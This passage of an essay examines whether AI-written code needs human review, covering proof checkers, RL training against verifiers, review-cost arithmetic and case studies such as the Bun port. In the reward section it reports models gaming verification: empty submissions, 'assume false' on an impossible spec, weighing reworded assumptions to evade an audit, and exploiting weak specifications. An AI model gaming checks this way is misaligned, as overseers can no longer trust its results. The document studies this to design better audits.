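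In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) uses the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, to show how much work proofs used to take. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof, so few companies used the technique. Kleppmann expects language models to write these proofs without expert guidance within a few years. Programmers could then stop reading generated code, because a proof checker would reject any program whose proof was faulty. This is close to the mildest version of the thesis, but the automatic check is much stronger than a test suite.

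### What a proof checker establishes

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny version of the squaring function adds up odd numbers instead of multiplying (1 + 3 + 5 = 9, for example):

```dafny
method Square(n: nat) returns (sq: nat)
  ensures sq == n * n
{
  sq := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant sq == i * i
  {
    sq := sq + 2 * i + 1;
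    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, here a single postcondition. The `invariant` lines are loop invariants, which must be true before the loop starts and after every pass. They don't change what the program does. Dafny needs them because it can't check a loop for every possible number of passes, so it works out what is true after the loop from the invariants alone.

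Dafny turns the program into proof obligations, which are logical statements that must all be true for the program to meet its specification:

- The invariants are true at the start, when `sq` and `i` are both 0.
- Each pass keeps them true. If `sq` is i², adding 2i + 1 makes it (i + 1)².
- When the loop ends, `i` equals `n`, so `sq` is n².
- The loop does end, because n − i gets smaller on every pass.

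An automatic solver tries to prove each obligation. If it proves them all, the function returns the right square for every input, including ones nobody would think to test. If the programmer had written `2 * i` instead of `2 * i + 1`, Dafny would report that the loop doesn't maintain the invariant.

Dafny would also report an error if someone deleted the line `invariant sq == i * i`, although the program would still compute squares correctly. Such a verifier is sound but incomplete, meaning it rejects some correct programs. In the earlier formula for the share of accepted programs that are correct, f is zero as far as the specification goes, but s, the share of correct programs that pass, may be low. Most of the effort in verification goes into finding the annotations that get a correct program accepted.

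### Rice's theorem and the reply to it

Some incompleteness is unavoidable, as Rice's theorem shows. Suppose an algorithm D could always tell whether a function returns the square of its input. For any program P, we can write a function that runs P and then returns `x * x`. This function returns squares only if P finishes, so D could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that, so D can't exist. A similar argument rules out an algorithm for any other non-trivial property of what programs compute.

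The Qwen team cited Rice's theorem against the idea of a perfect verifier. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, answer that a proof checker has an easier task, because it only confirms that each step follows in a proof supplied for one particular program. It never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is correct. A model that writes both the code and the proof can also choose a program that is easy to prove correct from the many that would work. Rice's theorem therefore sets no particular limit on how often a model can produce proved code, and training can raise that rate.

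### Using the checker as a reward

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models against a proof checker and had to solve two problems. If the reward is only pass or fail, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, which is common when it must write a program and its proof together. A model can also pass without proving the intended specification, either by weakening the specification or by adding an `assume` statement, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof.

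To solve the first problem, they gave partial credit for each obligation proved. Before training, they counted the obligations of each category c that a task contains, N_c. If an attempt fails e_c of them, the share it proves is r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c, and its partial credit is the weighted average

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

When the model writes the code as well as the proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety conditions such as array bounds 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. For a task with two postconditions and three array accesses, an attempt that proves one postcondition and the safety of all three accesses gets (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67, while a pass-or-fail reward would give it 0. The counts come from the task, not the attempt, so a model can't increase its reward by adding a trivial invariant such as `true`.

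An audit deals with cheating. It compares the specification in the submitted program with the original, clause by clause, and searches for statements that let the program skip a proof. The complete score ranks the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything proved, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Dafny accepts the program, but the model altered the specification | −1 to 0 |
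| No submission | −1.5 |
| The model added an unproved assumption | −2 or less |

The audit was needed because Dafny accepted programs that didn't solve the task. In one episode, the model submitted an essentially empty program, which Dafny accepted because it contained nothing to prove. Another task had an impossible specification. It required a whole number whose square lies strictly between x and y whenever y − x is more than 2, but no whole number has a square between 4 and 8. The model worked this out and wrote `assume false`, from which anything follows, so Dafny accepted the program. The audit gave it a score of −3. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

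Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. For the largest model, training on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, brought the failure rate close to zero. However, the search for assumptions relies on a list of forbidden statements, so it can only catch tricks on that list.

Ma and colleagues also trained a separate model only to write annotations for correct code, and then froze its weights. While the main model learned to write programs, each submission was scored once with its own annotations and once with the frozen model's, and the main model received the higher score. In 165 of 1,589 test episodes on DafnyBench, the program passed only with the frozen model's annotations.

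The following results are for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to write both the code and the proof for 124 DafnyBench tasks held out from training.

| Training | Programs proved |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, partial credit, no specialist | 88.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, partial credit and specialist | 93.5% |

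The pass-or-fail run used the same checker, the same amount of training and its own specialist, but it gained only 4.9 points, compared with 27.4 for partial credit. A strict check therefore doesn't make a good training signal unless it also separates better failures from worse ones. The skill partly carried over to a language the model hadn't trained on. On a set of Rust programs for the Verus proof tool, the success rate rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

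On SWE-Proof, which adds formal specifications to the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the rate rose from 56.3% to 100%, or to 87.5% without the specialist. The perfect score needs some caution because the evaluation may have been smaller than described. Ma and colleagues describe a test set of 109 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 109 gives 56.3% or 87.5%, while 18 and 28 out of 32 do. A model that fails 9% of the time would still solve all 32 tasks in about one evaluation in twenty. Ma and colleagues also chose the version of the model that did best on the test set, which favours lucky results.

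General-purpose models can already do this work without this training. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4.7 proved 97.6% of the DafnyBench programs and 97.3% of those in SWE-Proof. The checks were also fast. Dafny had at most 30 seconds for each program, and generating text and updating the model took up most of each training step. These results support Kleppmann's forecast about cost, at least where the specification already exists.

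### A correct proof and a failing patch

For each bug, the SWE-Proof benchmark has a specification for a small Python program that models the behaviour the fix requires. The agent writes that program and proves it correct with Nagini, a verifier for Python. The proof does not cover the project's own code, which the agent does not touch.

In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues required both a proved Nagini program and a patch to the real project. The patch had to pass the project's tests, which the agent couldn't see. With training, the share of patches that passed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, or 79 of 109, at the last evaluation. The agent proved 95 of the 109 Nagini programs in that evaluation, so on at least 16 tasks it proved a model of the fix correct but submitted a patch that failed. This can happen because nothing in the proof connects the model program to the patch, so the agent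 can describe the right behaviour formally and then implement it wrongly. Some of the failed patches may have been correct, because OpenAI found many faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

It is unclear whether learning to prove programs made the agent better at fixing them. Without the specialist, patch success started at 62.4% and peaked at 68.8%, with no statistically significant trend. Each of these rates has a standard error of about four points, so the best results with and without the specialist are too close to tell apart.

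### How the models do without the checker

The most useful test of whether training can replace checking would be to remove the checker after training and measure how often the code is correct. Ma and colleagues don't report such a test. In all their evaluations, the agent had at least 20 turns to run the verifier, read its errors and try again.

Their closest evidence is the share of the agent's first submissions that passed, which rose during training from 52.8% to 66.9% on DafnyBench and from 58.7% to 82.5% on SWE-Proof. The agent could run the verifier before submitting, so these rates may still depend on the checker. But a failed submission may contain a correct program that lacks only an invariant.

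The agent also became better at using the checker. When its first submission failed on SWE-Proof, it eventually succeeded 27.6% of the time early in training and 89.3% late in training. On DafnyBench the rate rose from 38.2% to 53.7%. Since training improved the agent's use of feedback as well as reducing its need for it, a high final score doesn't show that a model could succeed without the checker.

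Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), comes closer to the missing experiment. Tan gave a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model one attempt at each Dafny problem, with no error messages, and used the checker only to score the result. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, where a proved program earns 1 and a program that compiles without a complete proof earns 0.1.

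Much of this gain came from exploiting flawed specifications. One problem, about packing cowbells, had the postcondition `result >= 0`, which the model satisfied by returning 0. Another specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, so the model called it. Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate a wider collection of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful and hard to exploit. With one attempt per problem, the reward on held-out tasks from this set peaked at 0.247 and fell back to 0.097. When the model had up to four attempts and saw the checker's errors after each failure, training raised the share of programs it proved from 9.7% to 31.1%. The model was small and old, so these results can't show what current models would do, but they don't support the idea that training against a proof checker soon makes the checker unnecessary.

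### Where the specification comes from

The cowbell specification was too weak, and Tan's model found the simplest program that met it without altering the specification. Incomplete specifications therefore cause the same problem for premise 3 as incomplete tests.

The problem gets worse when the model writes the specification itself. *Re:Form* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny code. When the models were rewarded for passing the verifier, their pass rate rose but their specifications became weaker, because a weak statement is easy to prove. The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference, meaning that they allow at least the same inputs and guarantee at least as much about the outputs. This stopped the decline. On programs with several interacting functions, the largest model wrote a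 specification that passed the verifier 14.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a model trained only on examples. But the method needs reference specifications, and another language model had written the ones used in *Re:Form*.

A model can also repeat an error from its code in the specification, just as it can in its own tests. For example, it could wrongly specify that every fourth year is a leap year and give a valid proof that `leap_b` follows that rule.

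### The case for proof

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) makes the fullest case for using proofs anyway. Leonardo de Moura, who created the programming language and proof assistant Lean, argues that any fixed set of tests can be overfitted, while a proof covers every input. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof, because a separate program called the kernel checks it. The kernel can be a few thousand lines long, small enough for people to audit completely and for others to rewrite independently as a cross-check. De Moura also wants the verifier to come from someone other than the AI's vendor, because a vendor checking its own AI's work would have a conflict of interest.

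De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. Claude, with little human guidance and no special training in proof, rewrote it in Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem holds at every compression level for data smaller than one gibibyte.

The theorem is a strong guarantee, but a program that stored the data without making it smaller could still satisfy it. So could a compressor and decompressor that both misread the format in the same way, as agents did with the reversed data in Zstandard. Other software couldn't read the files such a pair produced. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests, which is evidence that other software can read its files, so the tests were still useful after the proof.

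The cowbell program shows that De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" is true only relative to the specification. De Moura accepts that specifications become the core of the engineering work, and suggests making them easier by using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification. The AI then writes a fast program and proves that the two always agree. o3 also compared fast and slow solutions, but only on selected inputs.

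Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs because tests cover too few inputs. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss the bug about 90% of the time. To compare tests with proofs, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write Lean programs for 189 small tasks, and 142 of the programs passed their tests. The model then had 50 attempts to prove each of those 142 correct and, if those failed, 50 to prove it wrong. It proved 29 correct and none wrong, which left 113 undecided.

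Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the undecided programs are probably correct, so the result gives little reason to distrust the tests on such simple tasks. But it shows that a model could often write correct code without being able to prove it correct, so at that time proof was not yet an easy replacement for testing. Opus 4.6 is several releases old, and the gap between writing correct code and proving it correct is probably smaller now.

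They also formalised six bugs from SWE-bench projects that the projects' tests had missed. One was in SymPy's function for generating derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, so it was wrong whenever the list was unsorted. For the list [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] as a derangement, even though neither item had moved. A specification that requires every item to change place rejects this result.

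Three of the six specifications were no longer than 28 lines, so they took little work to write. But the researchers wrote all six after the bugs were known, and selected them from about twenty attempts. They also aimed each specification at one bug. The one for derangements would accept a function that rejected every candidate and never generated anything. It is harder to specify a program well enough to catch bugs nobody has found yet. *Re:Form* cites an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to annotate 50 beginner-level programs.

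Kleppmann replies that writing a specification is still far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and that AI can help by translating between formal and ordinary language. He considers the risk of losing something in translation manageable. Amrollahi and colleagues propose that experts review each specification, which they consider easier than reviewing tests. A specification's literal meaning is unambiguous, though two reviewers may disagree about whether it captures what users want.

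That argument is convincing for a cryptographic library or a file format, where many people rely on the same precise requirements for years. It is weaker for everyday changes to an application. The median specification in SWE-Proof is 117 lines long, and most of the bugs its tasks are based on would take an experienced engineer less than an hour to fix. A reviewer might well find the patch quicker to read than the specification.

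### The parts that nobody proves

Verified programs still depend on code and assumptions outside the proof. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, examined Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote in Lean under human supervision. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a machine, and different parts of Axon have different levels of assurance:

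| Part of Axon | Assurance |
|---|---|
| Basic translation into machine instructions | a proof covers every program |
| Optimisations | no general proof, but a proved checker examines each result |
| Reading source text and printing assembly text | none |
| The formal model of how the machine behaves | none |

Each optimisation in Axon has to supply a certificate, evidence that the optimised program behaves like the original. If the checker rejects the certificate, Axon discards the optimisation and carries on. The agent's code for assigning variables to the machine's registers had a serious error that could overwrite a value the program still needed. The checker rejected the results, so the error couldn't produce a wrong program. This is a practical way to use unreliable code, but only because the checker runs every time.

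Testing found defects in the unproved parts of Axon. Rinard's testing system, ACDC, generated 8,200 random assembly programs, ran each on a real machine and in Axon's model of it, and compared the results. It found a defect in 82% of cases. Some instructions printed with the wrong register, and the model put negative decimal numbers in the wrong order. Axon's correctness theorem is about the model, so the theorem remained true even where a real machine would have given a different answer.

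In another test, ACDC printed 13.77 million generated programs as source text and read them back, and every one failed. The printer and the parser used different syntax for variable declarations, and apparently nobody had tested them together. These failure rates exaggerate how often users would have encountered the defects, because one faulty instruction is enough to make a long random program fail, and a single mismatch in the first line caused all the failures in the second test.

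Coding agents then repaired everything that ACDC had found. Nine repairs to the parser, the printers and the machine model cost about $25 in total, and new random tests found no further defects. Another eight repairs changed the proved checker, mostly because it was rejecting valid certificates, and each time the agent updated the proof to match. The largest took 79 minutes, cost about $44, and produced 31 new lines of code and 196 new lines of proof. At seL4's rate, proving 31 lines would have taken about three working weeks.

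The two systems are too different to compare exactly, but Kleppmann predicted this kind of fall in cost. Cheaper proofs still could not have exposed the faults in the printer or the machine model. Finding those faults took random tests, run partly on a real machine.

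## When skipping the check would be justified

The most expensive repair to Axon's proved checker cost about $44. A check that cheap can be worthwhile even if it rarely finds anything. The second half of premise 5 covers the opposite case, where the remaining errors do so little harm that checking for them costs more than it saves. The premise also requires that somebody can know this, which is often harder to satisfy.

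### What a check is worth

Let e be the share of a model's programs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a check catches, L the average loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of one check. On average the check prevents a loss of e × d × L per program, so a team saves money by skipping it when

e × d × L < c

Suppose a review costs $25 and catches 80% of errors, each of which would cost $5,000. At an error rate of 1%, the review saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $40 per program, so it is worth paying for. At 0.1%, it saves only $4, so skipping it is cheaper. The break-even error rate is 0.625%, or one wrong program in 160, so the model doesn't have to be perfect to justify skipping the review.

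The loss from an error matters as much as the error rate. An error in a prototype that its author will throw away next week might cost $20 in rework, so the review could save at most $16 per program, even if every program were wrong. In a payment system where the average error costs $500,000, the same review is worth its cost as long as at least one program in 16,000 is wrong. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) similarly ties the amount of review to the harm a failure would do, as well as to how long the code will stay in use and how many people need to understand it.

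As models improve, paying people to read code should stop making sense well before running cheap automatic tests does. A test run that costs five cents and catches half of all $5,000 errors pays for itself until the error rate falls below one in 50,000.

e and d have to describe the code that reaches the check. For a test suite that the agent has already run and satisfied, d is close to zero. False alarms add to c. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct programs and each dispute takes $100 of somebody's time, the $25 review costs about $30 in total.

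L is hard to estimate when a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $100 each and the other costs $5 million. The average loss is about $5,100, but a team that has seen 200 errors has an 82% chance of having seen only the $100 kind. At a 1% error rate, a team that has seen only $100 errors would value the review at 80 cents per program, when it is worth about $41.

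### Showing that errors are rare

If a team checks n programs in independent trials and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. At an error rate of e, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − e)^n, which is about 5% when e is 3/n and smaller when e is higher. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one program in 10,000 is wrong, a team needs about 30,000 trials without an error, which cost $750,000 at $25 each. If one trial fails, the team needs about 47,000 trials in total.

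A model has to be much better than the target to pass this test reliably. If it gets one program in 20,000 wrong, which is half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need an error rate of about one in 300,000.

Deciding whether to drop one particular check takes less evidence. The cost rule depends on e × d, the share of programs in which the check catches an error, and the team can get that figure from its own records. The break-even catch rate is simply c / L:

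| Average loss per error | A $25 check pays if it catches at least one error in | Clean checks needed to show that it doesn't pay | Cost of those checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 20 programs | 60 | $1,500 |
| $5,000 | 200 programs | 600 | $15,000 |
| $500,000 | 20,000 programs | 60,000 | $1.5 million |

Many teams could collect the evidence in the first two rows within a few months. But this evidence leaves out every error that the check can't detect. If reviewers always approve `leap_b`, the function that gets the year 2100 wrong, the team could correctly conclude that their review isn't worth $25 and still ship the bug. To find out how often the code is wrong, the team needs a verifier that can detect the errors its usual check misses.

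Butler and Finelli examined the limits of testing life-critical software in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took as an example a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit would fail about once in ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average to see one failure.

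Extrapolating from early improvements doesn't solve the problem. The failure rate of one program that Butler and Finelli analysed fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% between its first bug fix and its sixth. If the trend had continued, testers would have reached the target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also point out that somebody has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

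Butler and Finelli considered letting three separately written versions of a program vote on each answer. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But if they really fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it. In an experiment they cite, 27 separately developed versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programs written by copies of one model are even less likely to fail independently.

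Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that if an observer knows nothing else about a program, t hours without a failure give only an even chance of another t hours without one. A program can run for months before a fault causes a failure. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, recounts that a fix to the servers in front of Microsoft 365 shipped in July with a bug that made them lock up under a certain kind of load. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months before the outage in November. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with it.

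Littlewood and Strigini also considered a development method that has succeeded on all n of its past projects. For someone with no prior opinion of the method, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next project therefore has a one-in-twelve chance of failing. A language model resembles such a method, but it can complete thousands of tasks in the time a company takes to finish ten projects. After 10,000 successes in a row, its estimated chance of failing the next task is about one in 10,000.

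A team that only wants to minimize its average cost can use this estimate instead of the 95% bound. If a check costs $25 and an error costs $5,000, the team could then stop checking after about 200 error-free results rather than 600. Both calculations assume that the next task resembles the earlier ones and that somebody correctly judged whether the earlier results contained errors.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that their earlier argument about the limits of testing still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt had shifted to whether the testing equipment was reliable, including the part that decides whether each answer is right. They added that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Their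 argument is strongest where an error would do the most harm. Most software needs far less reliability than an aircraft, so the argument would still allow checks to be dropped for much ordinary code.

### When a good record stops applying

A clean record on small bug fixes is weak evidence that a model will get a database migration right. A team that trusts the record may also give the model harder work, which raises the error rate just as the team stops looking for errors. Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a model always succeeds or always fails on a given kind of task, 30,000 successful trials spread over 300 kinds amount to only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is 1% instead of 0.01%.

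A new model version brings a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only a long period without failures can restore confidence afterwards. Retraining changes a model far more than a typical bug fix changes a program. Newer models are usually better, so an old record still has some value, but a better average can hide new failures on tasks that used to be safe. Developers release new models every few months, and a small team won't complete 30,000 checked tasks in that time.

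Errors also do more harm when many users share them. Suppose 10,000 companies ask models for the same payment component, and 0.1% of the answers are wrong. If the errors are independent, about ten companies get faulty code. If all the companies use one model that either solves the task every time or never does, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 10,000 get faulty code. The average number of faulty programs is ten in both cases, but 10,000 payment systems failing together would do far more harm than 10,000 separate failures, because customers would have no working alternative. A company that estimates L from its own past incidents will leave out this extra harm.

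The failure rate on ordinary inputs is almost irrelevant when someone may attack the code. A login function might give the wrong result for only one password in a billion, so normal use and random testing would almost never reveal the fault, but an attacker who finds that password can use it every time. For code that handles untrusted input, a team has to ask how likely it is that an exploitable flaw exists and that somebody will find it. Thousands of successful logins provide little evidence about either.

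### Auditing a sample

A team can also check a random sample of its changes. Suppose it accepts 10,000 changes a month, 0.1% of them are wrong, and the costs are the same as for the $25 review. Reviewing every change costs $250,000 and prevents about $40,000 of losses. Reviewing a random 300 costs $7,500 and can warn the team if quality drops. For example, if a new model version raises the error rate to 1%, these reviews have a 91% chance of finding at least one error that month.

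An audit's warning comes after much of the damage is done. At a 1% error rate, the month's changes contain about 100 errors, which would cost $500,000 in total if they all reached users. A full review would have prevented $400,000 of that loss. Audits therefore suit work where teams can undo mistakes quickly and no single mistake is ruinous. For the errors in the table that cost $500,000 each, a team auditing 300 changes a month would need nearly 17 years to collect 60,000 results.

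Auditing a sample also lets a team use a better verifier than would be practical for every change. An engineer might spend half a day on each of 20 changes, comparing the code with what the user wanted instead of repeating tests that the agent has already passed. The sample has to be random, or at least include changes that the model rated as safe.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a related system at CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must have a person review their later changes until their record improves. This takes less work than reviewing every change, but it depends on defects becoming visible, whereas a random audit can find them before any user does.

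### The comparison with compilers

Steve Troughton-Smith argued for dropping human review on the grounds that programmers don't audit their compilers' output. Auditing it would take more time than it saved, because machine code is slow to read, compiler errors are rare, and most bugs come from the source code. If a language model became equally dependable, reading its code would also waste time.

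The security company Trail of Bits heard this argument at a conference for AI engineers in New York. Supporters pointed out that some programmers in the 1980s had resisted C because it gave them less control than writing machine instructions directly. The company's *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (December 2025) replies that the comparison overlooks what a compiler guarantees. A compiler may rearrange a calculation to make it faster, but it has to preserve the program's meaning, and any failure to do so is a bug in the compiler. A language model works from an ambiguous request and may interpret it differently each time.

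Trail of Bits also tested a request that seems unambiguous. It asked three leading models of the time to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to a whole number, and all three wrote `return n + 1`. In C, adding 1 to the largest number that fits in the type has no defined result, while Python returns a larger number. None of their responses mentioned the difference.

This example is weaker than it looks, because the Python function gives the right answer for every input on which the C function has a defined result, which is all a C compiler has to do. The difficulty is that the original programmer may have relied on what one particular compiler did at the limit, and neither a model nor anyone else could tell that from the C code.

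The article describes a second, more damaging case. A developer asked Claude to fix a crash in Vendetect, a tool that finds copied code. Claude blamed a recursive function, meaning one that calls itself, and rewrote it. The crash stopped, but the tool now reported nothing, and its failing unit tests exposed the mistake. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the developer's computer treated as the same file. Models have improved since then, but the case shows why a symptom going away is poor evidence that the repair is correct.

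There are two ways to get a formal guarantee about a compiler. One is to prove that, for every valid source program, the compiler's output behaves as the source requires. After that, nobody needs to check individual outputs. The other is to leave the compiler unproved and check each translation, accepting the output only if it matches its source program. Axon uses a general proof for its basic translation and checks every optimisation separately.

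Only the second method is realistic for a language model. Nobody knows how to prove that billions of learned weights produce correct code for every request, and English requests are too imprecise to define "correct" exactly. But once there is a formal specification, a proof checker such as Dafny can check each program against it. So the strict form of the compiler comparison supports checking every output, though a machine could do it.

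Most compilers in everyday use have no such proof. People trust them because millions of programmers have run the same compiler on many kinds of code and reported bugs, which were then fixed. A language model can build up a record too, but each program it writes is new, and developers replace models much sooner than compilers. Programmers also still test the programs their compilers produce. The comparison with everyday compilers is therefore a fair argument for using generated code without reading it, but a poor argument for skipping tests.

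### Which checks teams have dropped

Two years ago, Addy Osmani advised programmers to review every line of generated code. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) now says this is unnecessary, though every change still needs some review and a person responsible for shipping it. Osmani expects the pace of change in each industry to depend on what it costs to check work nobody has read and to undo a failure the checks miss. This is close to the cost rule. Osmani, who helps build a tool that writes code, acknowledges not being neutral.

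Anthropic uses this arrangement. According to Osmani, its typical engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, far more than anyone could read carefully. An automated Claude reviewer examines almost every change, and engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The company no longer has people read every line carefully, but it still runs tests, and a person still approves each change and decides how closely to look at it.

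Anthropic also estimated that automated review of every change would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is a substantial gain, because these bugs had got past the checks in use at the time. For the bugs that do the most visible harm, however, d may be well below the 80% in the earlier example.

Osmani also cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects. Most of the others shared knowledge, suggested a better approach or maintained the team's standards. The cost rule counts only the defects. A team that stops reading code because errors have become rare loses these other benefits, and may later have nobody who understands the system well enough to audit it.

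A team can also lose a check without deciding to. Osmani describes a widely read post by an engineer, two weeks into a job at a large company, who spent the days pressing enter to approve code that nobody read. The approval step remained but no longer involved any judgement. A study by the analytics company Faros AI, which Osmani cites in the earlier essay, suggests that this isn't an isolated case. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the number of changes they merged without review rose by 31%. Osmani attributes the rise to reviewers who could not keep up.

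The magazine LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, with sponsorship from CodeRabbit. Kerner reports that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, which means that many organisations must be doing both.

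The quality of that manual review varies. In the same survey, 58% said they understand what the code is meant to do but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 14% had clear standards they apply consistently. CodeRabbit benefits if companies think their reviewers are overwhelmed, which is a reason for some caution about these figures. But it doesn't obviously benefit from the finding that most people still review by hand.

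### Porting Bun without reading every line

The most detailed public case is Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, supervised up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it had an interest in the project's success.

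The port added just over a million lines. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 3,400 hours to read them, or nearly two years of full-time work. Sumner read a good deal of the code next to the original but relied mainly on other checks:

- The Rust compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig allows.
- Bun's own test suite had to pass on all six supported platforms. On one Linux system it ran 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. The port skipped and deleted none of the tests, and Sumner confirmed that they were really running.
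- For each copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others reviewed it in separate sessions. They saw only the changes, with none of the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to look for faults.

The reviewing copies found real problems. In one case, the new code compiled without errors but would have released memory that another library was still using. These reviews are self-verification, while the compiler and the test suite are external verifiers. The tests were especially valuable because they existed before the port and don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

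The team kept checking the code after the merge. It completed eleven rounds of security review with an AI tool and began running Bun's parsers continuously on generated inputs. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. One came from a line inside an assertion, a check that something the programmer expects is true. Zig runs such a line in every build, but the Rust version removed it from the release build that users receive. The debug build worked, so testing only that build would have missed the fault.

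The port has worked well in use. Sumner reports that it fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig release. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the port since June 17, and Sumner says that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun not yet officially released, which supports the claim that Claude Code uses the port.

Bun is good evidence that a team can accept a very large change without people reading all of it. But the case was unusually favourable, because the old program defined the right behaviour in detail and a large test suite already covered it. Someone who asks an agent for a new feature usually has neither. In that more common situation, maintainers of SWE-bench projects would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

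### Defects and outages

In a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, 81% said they had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, *AI code causes real world production outages*, 2026). They also said that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their engineers fully understood it. Coleman Parkes, an independent research firm, ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026).

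The 81% figure doesn't show that AI-written code fails more often than other code. Large companies with complex systems have outages anyway, and once AI tools write much of their code, many outages will involve AI-written code. The survey doesn't compare AI-written code with human-written code or count incidents per change. In the Faros study, which compares teams by their use of AI, incidents per merged change rose by 243% as use increased. But Faros also sells to these companies, and teams that adopted more AI may have changed in other ways.

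Other broad surveys had less dramatic results. DX, a company that studies software teams, found that in the second quarter of 2026 code had become easier to maintain, but engineers had become less confident about changing it. The share of changes that cause a failure had also become more volatile, moving by three percentage points at many organisations, against a benchmark of 4%. TechTarget (2025) reports that Google's 2025 survey of software delivery still linked AI use to less stable releases, but no longer to slower delivery.

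Two studies of public projects directly compare coding agents' work with human work. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed changes that projects had accepted from five coding agents and looked for later repairs. They used human judges and a language model to confirm that each repair addressed a fault in the earlier change. Over the same period, 3.68% of the agents' changes needed such a repair within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

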